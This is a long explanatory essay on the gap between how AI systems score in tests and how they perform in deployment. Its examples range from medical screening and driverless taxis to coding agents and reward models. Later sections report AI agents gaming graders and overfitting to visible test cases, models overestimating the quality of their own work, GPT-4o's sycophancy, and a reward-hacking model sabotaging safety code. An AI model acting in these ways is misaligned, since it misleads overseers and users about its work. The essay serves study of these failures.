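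Later studies of Google's system suggest that the classifier itself remains accurate in clinical use. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and others reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists reading the same photographs, and both had a specificity of about 95%. In 2025 Arthur Brant and others checked about 1% of the patients the system had screened at 45 sites in southern India. The system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. Only about 4% of the patients with usable photographs had severe disease, so around half of the positive results were false alarms. About 13% of the photographs were still too poor to grade.

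### Models that age

Michigan's 2021 study tested Epic's model on patients from at least three years after those used to develop it. The model's age may have hurt its performance, but the hospital was different too, so the study can't separate the two effects. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, isolated the effect of age by simulating deployments on old records. They used 32 series covering weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 shares. For each series and each of four types of model, they repeatedly picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from a later time. They then divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training.

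Prediction quality declined as models aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of series and model, sometimes slowly and sometimes suddenly. On one weather series, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. Sometimes the median error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, which a monitor tracking only the median would miss. Training on three months of weather data instead of a full year produced errors that rose and fell with the seasons and had higher peaks.

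Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data and that the remedy lies in the models. The first claim is hard to accept as stated, because a frozen model is a fixed function and its expected error can change only if the distribution of inputs and labels changes. Vela and colleagues had excluded abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, but its level and its relation to the inputs could still move. Their results show that watching the target for sudden jumps is not enough, and that some models tolerate the same drift far better than others.

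For some of these series, the choice of target may matter more than the loss. A random forest predicts averages of values in its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest of them, whichever loss it minimises. Training it to predict the daily change in price would probably help more than changing the loss. Elsewhere the obvious remedy is retraining, but that requires fresh labels and a reliable sign that it is due, and Vela and colleagues note that healthcare has tended to avoid automatic retraining because of the risks. Models don't always degrade quickly. Dutta and colleagues tracked the second sepsis model week by week from March to August 2024, about a year after the period covered by its training data, and detected no decline, though less than six months is too short to rule out a slow one.

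### Animal cameras at new sites

A model can also fail as soon as it is used in a new setting. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that biologists routinely mistake a good benchmark score for evidence that a model will work elsewhere. Their starkest example is a 2020 study by Michael Tabak and others, who trained a network on more than 3 million photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in 18 US studies. The network was about 97% accurate on photographs from the same sources, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other data sets from the same region.

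This is a change of inputs, with new backgrounds, distances, angles and species. A developer could treat the 18 studies as separate environments and penalise features that aren't stable across them, but the DomainBed results, which include wildlife-camera photographs, give little reason to expect much improvement. Collecting photographs from the new site would be a safer choice.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further and call most, if not all, current measures of transferability severely misleading outside narrow settings. That seems too strong. The 36% is the worst result, not a typical one, and the comparisons of many trained models show that a benchmark can badly overstate accuracy at a new site and still rank the models roughly correctly. Sometimes the ranking is wrong too. In a study of bird flocks that they cite, the models with the best computer-vision scores didn't give the most accurate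 results when researchers checked them by hand. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's practical advice is sound in either case. They want authors to publish their test images, state the conditions in which they expect a score to hold, and link to tools that let users try a model on their own labelled pictures before adopting it.

### Randomised trials of mammography

AI-supported breast screening has the best evidence of any system here, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although there are too few radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI arm, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk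 score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises a later analysis, in which the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 and radiologists with AI support had 44% less reading work.

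The number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, is a better measure of benefit than a higher detection rate, because some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support is no worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms.

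The gap was probably so small here partly because a screening programme photographs every woman in much the same way, and partly because of the workflow, in which the software decided how much attention an image got while a radiologist still read every one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different workflow, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study. There, the software acted as an independent third reader after two radiologists who couldn't see its results, and it could send an image for discussion even if neither of them had picked it out. That arrangement also beat standard reading, but because two radiologists still read each image, it doesn't save reading time as MASAI did.

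Comparisons between systems also hint at how much a better loss could add. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. Radiologists had already detected the first group, so progress on it may partly reflect closer agreement with radiologists. If so, the training labels should include more interval cancers, with their later diagnoses. The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other systems tested on data from the same programme had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928. When separately built systems perform this similarly, a new loss is unlikely to improve results much unless the data change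 as well. The paper suggests that accuracy may have reached a plateau, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine the software with radiologists.

### Driverless taxis on city streets and freeways

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By Waymo's own analysis, they covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer over that distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes with a serious injury or a death.

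The human figure comes from police records for the same cities. Waymo adjusted it for the districts where its cars drive most, and raised it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%. An outside analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, covered about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Rates differed by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. The two analyses agree so closely on injuries that it is hard to doubt that the cars are much safer than human drivers on these streets.

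Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars entered closed sections in 2026. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated both recognition and priorities on all 3,871 affected cars by the end of June and resumed freeway driving.

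The incidents continued, with eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101. The next day, on another freeway, a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state banned the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo then filed another recall and was still working on the remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

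Nobody was hurt in the 11 closed-lane incidents, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if the incidents were independent, the absence of injuries is statistically compatible with an injury risk as high as 24% per incident. An injury rate per million miles is also barely affected by events this rare.

Rare events were one part of the gap. The priorities in the first recall look like another, because the software weighed hazards against each other in a way that didn't match the harm each could cause. A change of objective is most plausible as a remedy in this case, but Waymo didn't specify whether the priorities came from a training loss or from rules that engineers wrote by hand. It had also already adjusted them in June, and cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Changing the weighting doesn't help if the car fails to recognise the closure. Fixing that requires more examples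 of cones, signs and police cars in unusual arrangements.

In two similar recalls, the software reacted to the hazard but then chose the wrong action, so better recognition alone might not have been enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off again while its lights were still flashing. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations now under investigation came after Waymo's fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed down for floodwater but didn't always stop.

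### Selected deployments and altered outcomes

Organisations choose where to use a system and withdraw it where it does badly. Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out, and while they stay off freeways, the company's record will contain no new freeway failures. Vela and colleagues included only models that predicted well at the start. Hospitals that publish evaluations of a sepsis model have researchers who can do them, and many other hospitals may not. This selection does not make the results wrong, but an average over the chosen places is a poor forecast for the next one.

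Predictions also change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge them, a form of performative prediction. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 10 of those cases, only 20 of the alerts will look correct, and the model will seem less accurate because it helped. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as possibly infected when a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders is more likely to be counted as correct. In the comparison of Epic's two versions, only the new one was triggering alerts, which may have inflated its measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and the old model had been triggering alerts before then. The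 silent test in Boston avoids the problem, but it can't show whether alerts save lives.

Before-and-after comparisons don't help much in judging whether a model itself improves outcomes. Dutta and colleagues discuss one in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. That study identified its patients from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no one's treatment improves. Randomisation deals with this problem, but it measures the combined effect of the model and the way it is used. The result of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, reflects the software, the triage rule and the radiologists together.

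None of these studies compares losses directly. The closest comparison is between product versions, which may also differ in data, target and model. A hospital could run a cleaner test inexpensively by training two sepsis models on the same records with different losses, running both silently on the same patients, and setting their thresholds so that they raise equally many alerts. If one model caught 63% of cases and the other 60%, and they disagreed on a tenth of the cases, about 870 patients with sepsis would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Michigan recorded 1,345 such patients in four months.

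## Language-model agents: hidden tests, realistic requests and reward signals

A sepsis model scores each patient, and a doctor decides how to respond. A language-model agent does much more of the work itself. It may spend hours writing and running programs, test the result, and choose when to hand it over. Its developers can overestimate its ability because their benchmarks differ from what customers ask for. The agent can also overestimate the quality of its work because the cases it tests differ from those that arise when the work is used.

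### Provided cases and hidden cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's own tests predict the performance of its finished work. It gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, which included designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The agents had 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task, and a set of cases to test on. The benchmark then scored the finished work on hidden cases, where 0 is the score of the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 54.6, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2.

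On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score the provided and hidden cases by the same formula, scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases. They call this difference the deployment gap, although the hidden cases are also part of the benchmark and nobody used the models' work in practice. They also had each model read the log of its own run and predict its score on the hidden cases. All 14 models overestimated it, by 21 points on average, and the ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the true score did so in only 55% of runs.

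| Provided cases, compared with the hidden ones | Tasks | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 and 54.3 |
| With answers included | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 and 34.9 |
| Different by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 and 69.9 |

The gap could come from distribution shift or from overfitting, in which agents fit their work to the particular cases they can see. On the nine tasks where both sets come from the same source, there is no shift, so any gap comes from overfitting or chance. On five of those tasks, the gap was at most 3.1 points. Hours of testing against the same cases had inflated the agents' scores very little, much as years of tuning on the ImageNet test images had done little to inflate scores there. Shift better explains the largest gaps, including 67 points on detecting faults in unfamiliar machines and 70 points on filling in the cloudy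 parts of satellite images from new regions. These two tasks account for more than a third of the total gap, and without them the average is about 12 points.

Overfitting still did a lot of damage on some tasks. The other four tasks with similar cases had gaps of 3.8, 6.8, 25.1 and 54.3 points. The 25.1-point gap was on a task to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the interpreter that runs every program. In software, one wrong answer can also void an otherwise good solution. If each new workload has a 2% chance of exposing a bug, 50 hidden workloads have a 64% chance of exposing at least one, even after an agent has fixed every bug that its practice workloads reveal. In the benchmark, one in seven software attempts passed every check on the provided workloads but scored zero on the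 hidden ones.

A small gap doesn't rule out overfitting either, since the hidden cases may be easier. The average gap was only 3.1 points on the task of designing concrete buildings. But when Cole and colleagues compared six of the models with the best known designs, the models' gap was about 11 points larger than the designs' gap. About half of that excess was associated with the size of the buildings.

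The choice of tasks affects the average too. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a leading agent's average score over three attempts reached two-thirds of the way from the starting solution's score to the estimated ceiling. They kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks. A filter that favours low hidden scores probably also favours large gaps, so 18 points is not an estimate for ordinary engineering work. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, supplies AI developers with experts and tasks for training and testing models, so it gains if developers conclude that their agents need more of these. It has released the tasks and the agents' logs, so others can check the results.

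Scores on the provided cases are still useful for comparing attempts. When Cole and colleagues used these scores to pick the best of eight attempts, the chosen attempt scored 6.4 points higher on the hidden cases than a random one, about half the gain from choosing by the hidden scores themselves. The models also ranked almost the same on both sets of cases. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones, with a gap of 35 points between its two scores.

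More checking against the same cases did not help. Cole and colleagues gave two models another hour to improve finished work on two tasks, with or without an instruction to compare each change with the current version. The instruction made the agents about seven times as likely to return the work unchanged, but the average hidden score stayed the same. In nearly nine out of ten runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases held steady or rose. In half of all runs on the benchmark, the agent noted a risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as optimistic as for the others. The agents needed other kinds of cases, which they would have had to think of and build themselves.

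### What people ask for

Many tests of coding agents use SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problems in open-source software. The agent reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared these descriptions with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents during their work. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, without changing the code or the tests.

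All seven models tested solved fewer tasks. The average success rate fell from 46.8% to 40.4%, a mean relative fall of 13.6%. Most of the fall came from missing information, and casual wording had small effects. For bugs, stating what the program should do raised the success rate by 8 points. For new features, stating why the user wanted them raised it by up to 7 points. Instructions for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference.

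Probably no loss function could eliminate all of this fall. If a developer writes only that a program crashes on empty input, the right fix might be to return nothing or to show an error message, and the tests may accept only one. A better agent could look for clues in the surrounding code, but in this evaluation it couldn't ask the developer. Real users can answer questions and correct a first attempt, so the fall may be smaller in everyday use. None of the seven models was a flagship from the leading US developers, and a stronger model might infer more from the same few words.

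A change of language can hurt performance much more. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) cites tests in which agents had to call software tools and fill in their settings. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields where the software expected English ones. The right answer is clear in these cases, so more training examples in other languages could plausibly fix the problem without a new loss function.

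### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

Automated tests are themselves a proxy for what a software project needs. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches by AI agents. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, and these four did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. About nine in ten of the agents' patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

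That estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets 50%. Acceptance was on average 24 points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions would fix many of the faults and doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

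A maintainer's approval is an imperfect measure too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to speed up software and that maintainers accepted. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Twenty-eight of the changes came with tests, but for 17 of them the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 proposed changes from five coding agents and a comparison group of people. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people. This difference doesn't show that Codex programs better than people, because people decide which jobs to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves.

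Some newer benchmarks score solutions by a maintainer's standards. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, describes one in *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, though newer models have since done better. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online. This kind of score is closer to what users want, and developers could use it for training as well as testing.

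### Sutskever's explanation

In Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever discussed why models did so well on difficult evaluations but had so little economic effect. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first.

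Sutskever's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have to choose the tasks, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the evaluations they want to do well on at release. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on those evaluations and disappoint elsewhere. He compares such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but will probably have a worse career than a student who also does well after only 100 hours of practice.

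The evidence partly supports this. METR's result is consistent with training that rewarded agents for passing tests and gave them no reason to write code that a maintainer would like, but it would also be expected if nobody had told the agents what the maintainers wanted. The fall on realistic requests fits less well, since casual wording did little harm and missing information would hinder a human programmer too. In the engineering tasks, both the provided and the hidden cases were new, so training on familiar benchmarks can't directly explain the difference between them, though it could explain a tendency to fit whatever cases the agents can see. Cole and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded agents for passing tests they could see, but they call this speculative and did not test it.

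Benchmark scores partly predict how well models work as agents. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models' scores on standard benchmarks with their handling of simulated banking requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but it scored 40 out of 100 on choosing the right action for a customer, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.

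Newer models' results fit less well with a general failure to generalise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Specialised practice could explain that score, but the model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems, and no developer could have trained it on solutions that didn't exist. Cole and colleagues used the same model to decide which engineering tasks were hard enough to keep, so its score of 44.2 on those tasks is a less sharp contrast than it looks.

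Scores on the engineering tasks have also risen. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and its successor 54.6, though the earlier version was another of the models used for filtering, which may exaggerate the rise. The newer model still scored 14.5 points lower on hidden cases than on provided ones, close to the typical gap. Outside benchmarks, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models speed up software developers, whereas those of early 2025 had slowed experienced ones down. METR now considers its trial method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. It thinks the real gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

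So newer models do carry skills over to unfamiliar problems, at least where they can check their answers. They are much worse at judging whether their solutions will work in conditions they can't check. A direct test of Sutskever's account would train two copies of a model on tasks that differ only in how closely they resemble the popular benchmarks, then compare the copies on ordinary work.

Sutskever does not expect a better reward signal alone to solve the problem. An agent often gets a single score at the end of a long task, and a value function could estimate along the way how well the task is going. He thinks this would make training faster but wouldn't achieve anything that slower training couldn't. In the interview, he puts more hope in systems that keep learning while they work, as continual-learning methods try to do.

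### Over-optimising a reward

No automated test can settle which of two conversational answers is better. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If $r$ is its score for an answer and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the usual loss on each comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{preferred})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

When the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, the reward model assigns an 88% probability that people chose it, and the loss is 0.13. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model is a surrogate for people's judgement, training will favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as those it rates correctly.

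In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model pushes a reward too far. Asking people about every answer would have been expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They measured how far the language model had moved by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in true reward, as judged by the large model, followed

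$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the errors of the smaller reward model eat into the gain. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Here it is for $\alpha=1$ and two values of $\beta$:

| $d$ | Divergence, $d^2$ | True gain, $\beta=0.25$ | True gain, $\beta=0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
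| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 25 | −1.25 | 1.88 |

With $\beta=0.25$, the gain peaks at $d=2$ and falls to zero at $d=4$. A model reaches $d=2$ by keeping the best of about 150 answers, but reaching $d=4$ would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move a model much farther. Its curve also rises and then falls, but the decline is more gradual because $\log d$ replaces the second $d$. The smaller reward model's score can keep rising after the true reward has started to fall, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the peak.

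### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from May 2025, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version three days later, having concluded that such behaviour was unpleasant and could be dangerous, for instance to users' mental health.

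The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

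Changing only the weight of an extra reward signal can change which answer scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the ratings have a weight of 0.25, the honest answer wins by 0.875 to 0.775. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.3 to 1.1. The two answers tie at a weight of 0.5.

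OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same immediate approval that the new signal rewarded. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

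### Repairing the reward

The most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting one, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $y$ is the model's answer to the request $x$. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Gao and the others, this penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the model from moving as far, but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. In the table, a penalty could hold the model near $d=2$, where the gain is 1, but couldn't raise that peak. The developer also has to find out where the peak is, and this takes some measurement of the true reward.

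A better reward model can raise the peak. Halving $\beta$ doubles the highest gain from 1 to 2 and moves it to $d=4$. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. But a reward model can rely on spurious features, just as an image classifier can, and more comparisons of the same sort won't necessarily fix this.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained the models on one of three collections of human or automatic judgements at a time and tested them on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the collection used for training and 68.1% on the others. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 1.2 points, so the models could do almost as well there without them. In one collection, the makers had produced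 the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, so details unrelated to the question became a sign of a bad answer.

Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gave more weight to the comparisons that the text-only model got wrong. This raised average accuracy on the unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%, still well below the accuracy on familiar data. The reweighted loss clearly improves performance under a shift without group labels, but the developer has to guess which shortcut to look for.

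Another option is to vary the training tasks more. In robotics, developers vary the lighting, friction and delays in a simulator so that the robot can cope with a real room. Liu and colleagues propose similar variation for language-model agents, by training them with typing errors, several languages, similar tools, failing services and tools that charge hidden fees. They do not test the proposal, but it has some indirect support from image recognition, where variety in the training data explained most of CLIP's robustness.

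Varied tasks may not be enough if the agent can earn full reward by fitting the cases it is given. In the engineering benchmark, Cole and colleagues analysed failures on seven tasks where the provided cases were especially misleading. On five, the agent's main mistake was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones. Training could copy the benchmark by giving the agent some cases and scoring it on others of a different kind. A shortcut that works only on the visible cases would then earn little reward, and an agent that invented its own difficult tests would do better. The hidden cases would still have to resemble the agent's later work.

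Agents can also raise their reward by attacking the scoring, which is one form of reward hacking. Cole and colleagues found attempts to gain points without doing the intended work in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the benchmark ran its own clean copy of the checking code on a separate machine. Developers can use the same protection in training, but it won't catch every exploit, because an agent may also find a real weakness in the task.

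When a model does learn to hack its graders, changing the training instructions can limit the damage. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a model that was taught about ways to cheat and then trained on real coding tasks with exploitable graders. Once it cheated regularly, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks. When asked to work on safety research code, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. Anthropic then repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

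The reward was the same with and without that line, so the improvement didn't come from a better objective. Plausibly, a model that cheats against the developer's wishes learns to disregard those wishes in other situations too, and giving it permission to cheat prevents this. The method doesn't stop the model from gaming its coding tests, so the model is still a poor programmer.

### Making rare failures predictable

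Even a well-trained system will sometimes fail, and a test of reasonable size may not include its worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss the problem, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred that trigger it.

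In 2025 Erik Jones and others proposed a way to forecast such failures. They give every test prompt a risk score, which measures how close it came to causing a failure. Let $S(\tau)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\tau$. Among the highest scores, $\log S(\tau)$ is often close to a straight line, $a\tau+b$, so the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed is about

$$\hat Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

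For example, if one prompt in a thousand scores above 3, and every further tenfold increase in rarity adds 1, then one in a million should score above 6. The forecast can be far too low if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test didn't include, because the line then describes only the common kinds. On real prompts labelled toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tried.

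They respond by changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each step, training splits a large collection of prompts at random into a small set, which stands in for the developer's test, and a large one, which stands in for deployment. It uses the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large set. The loss is then a weighted sum of squared forecast errors:

$$\sum_j w_j\big(\hat Q_j-Y_j\big)^2$$

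Here $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the large set and $\hat Q_j$ is its forecast. An extra term discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

A model can lower this loss by becoming riskier, which makes its failures easier to predict. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Training on the forecast error without a safeguard cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore uses the gradient for each prompt only when following it would lower that prompt's risk.

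With this safeguard, the squared error in the password experiment fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. Both kinds of training reduced the worst risk by about the same amount. In a simulated maze with rare traps, forecast training reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for a higher reward, which reduced it by a factor of 15. A simple correction to the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training.

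On the real toxic prompts, the first attempts with this method ruined the model's replies. A version that aims to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The largest language model trained in this work had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

In the password experiment, the rare and dangerous prompts that a small test would usually miss made up 0.32% of each training collection. That was enough for the large sets to include some in most steps. A developer who wants the same benefit has to find or create such examples beforehand because, as with conditional value at risk, a kind of example that is missing from the training data has no effect on the loss.
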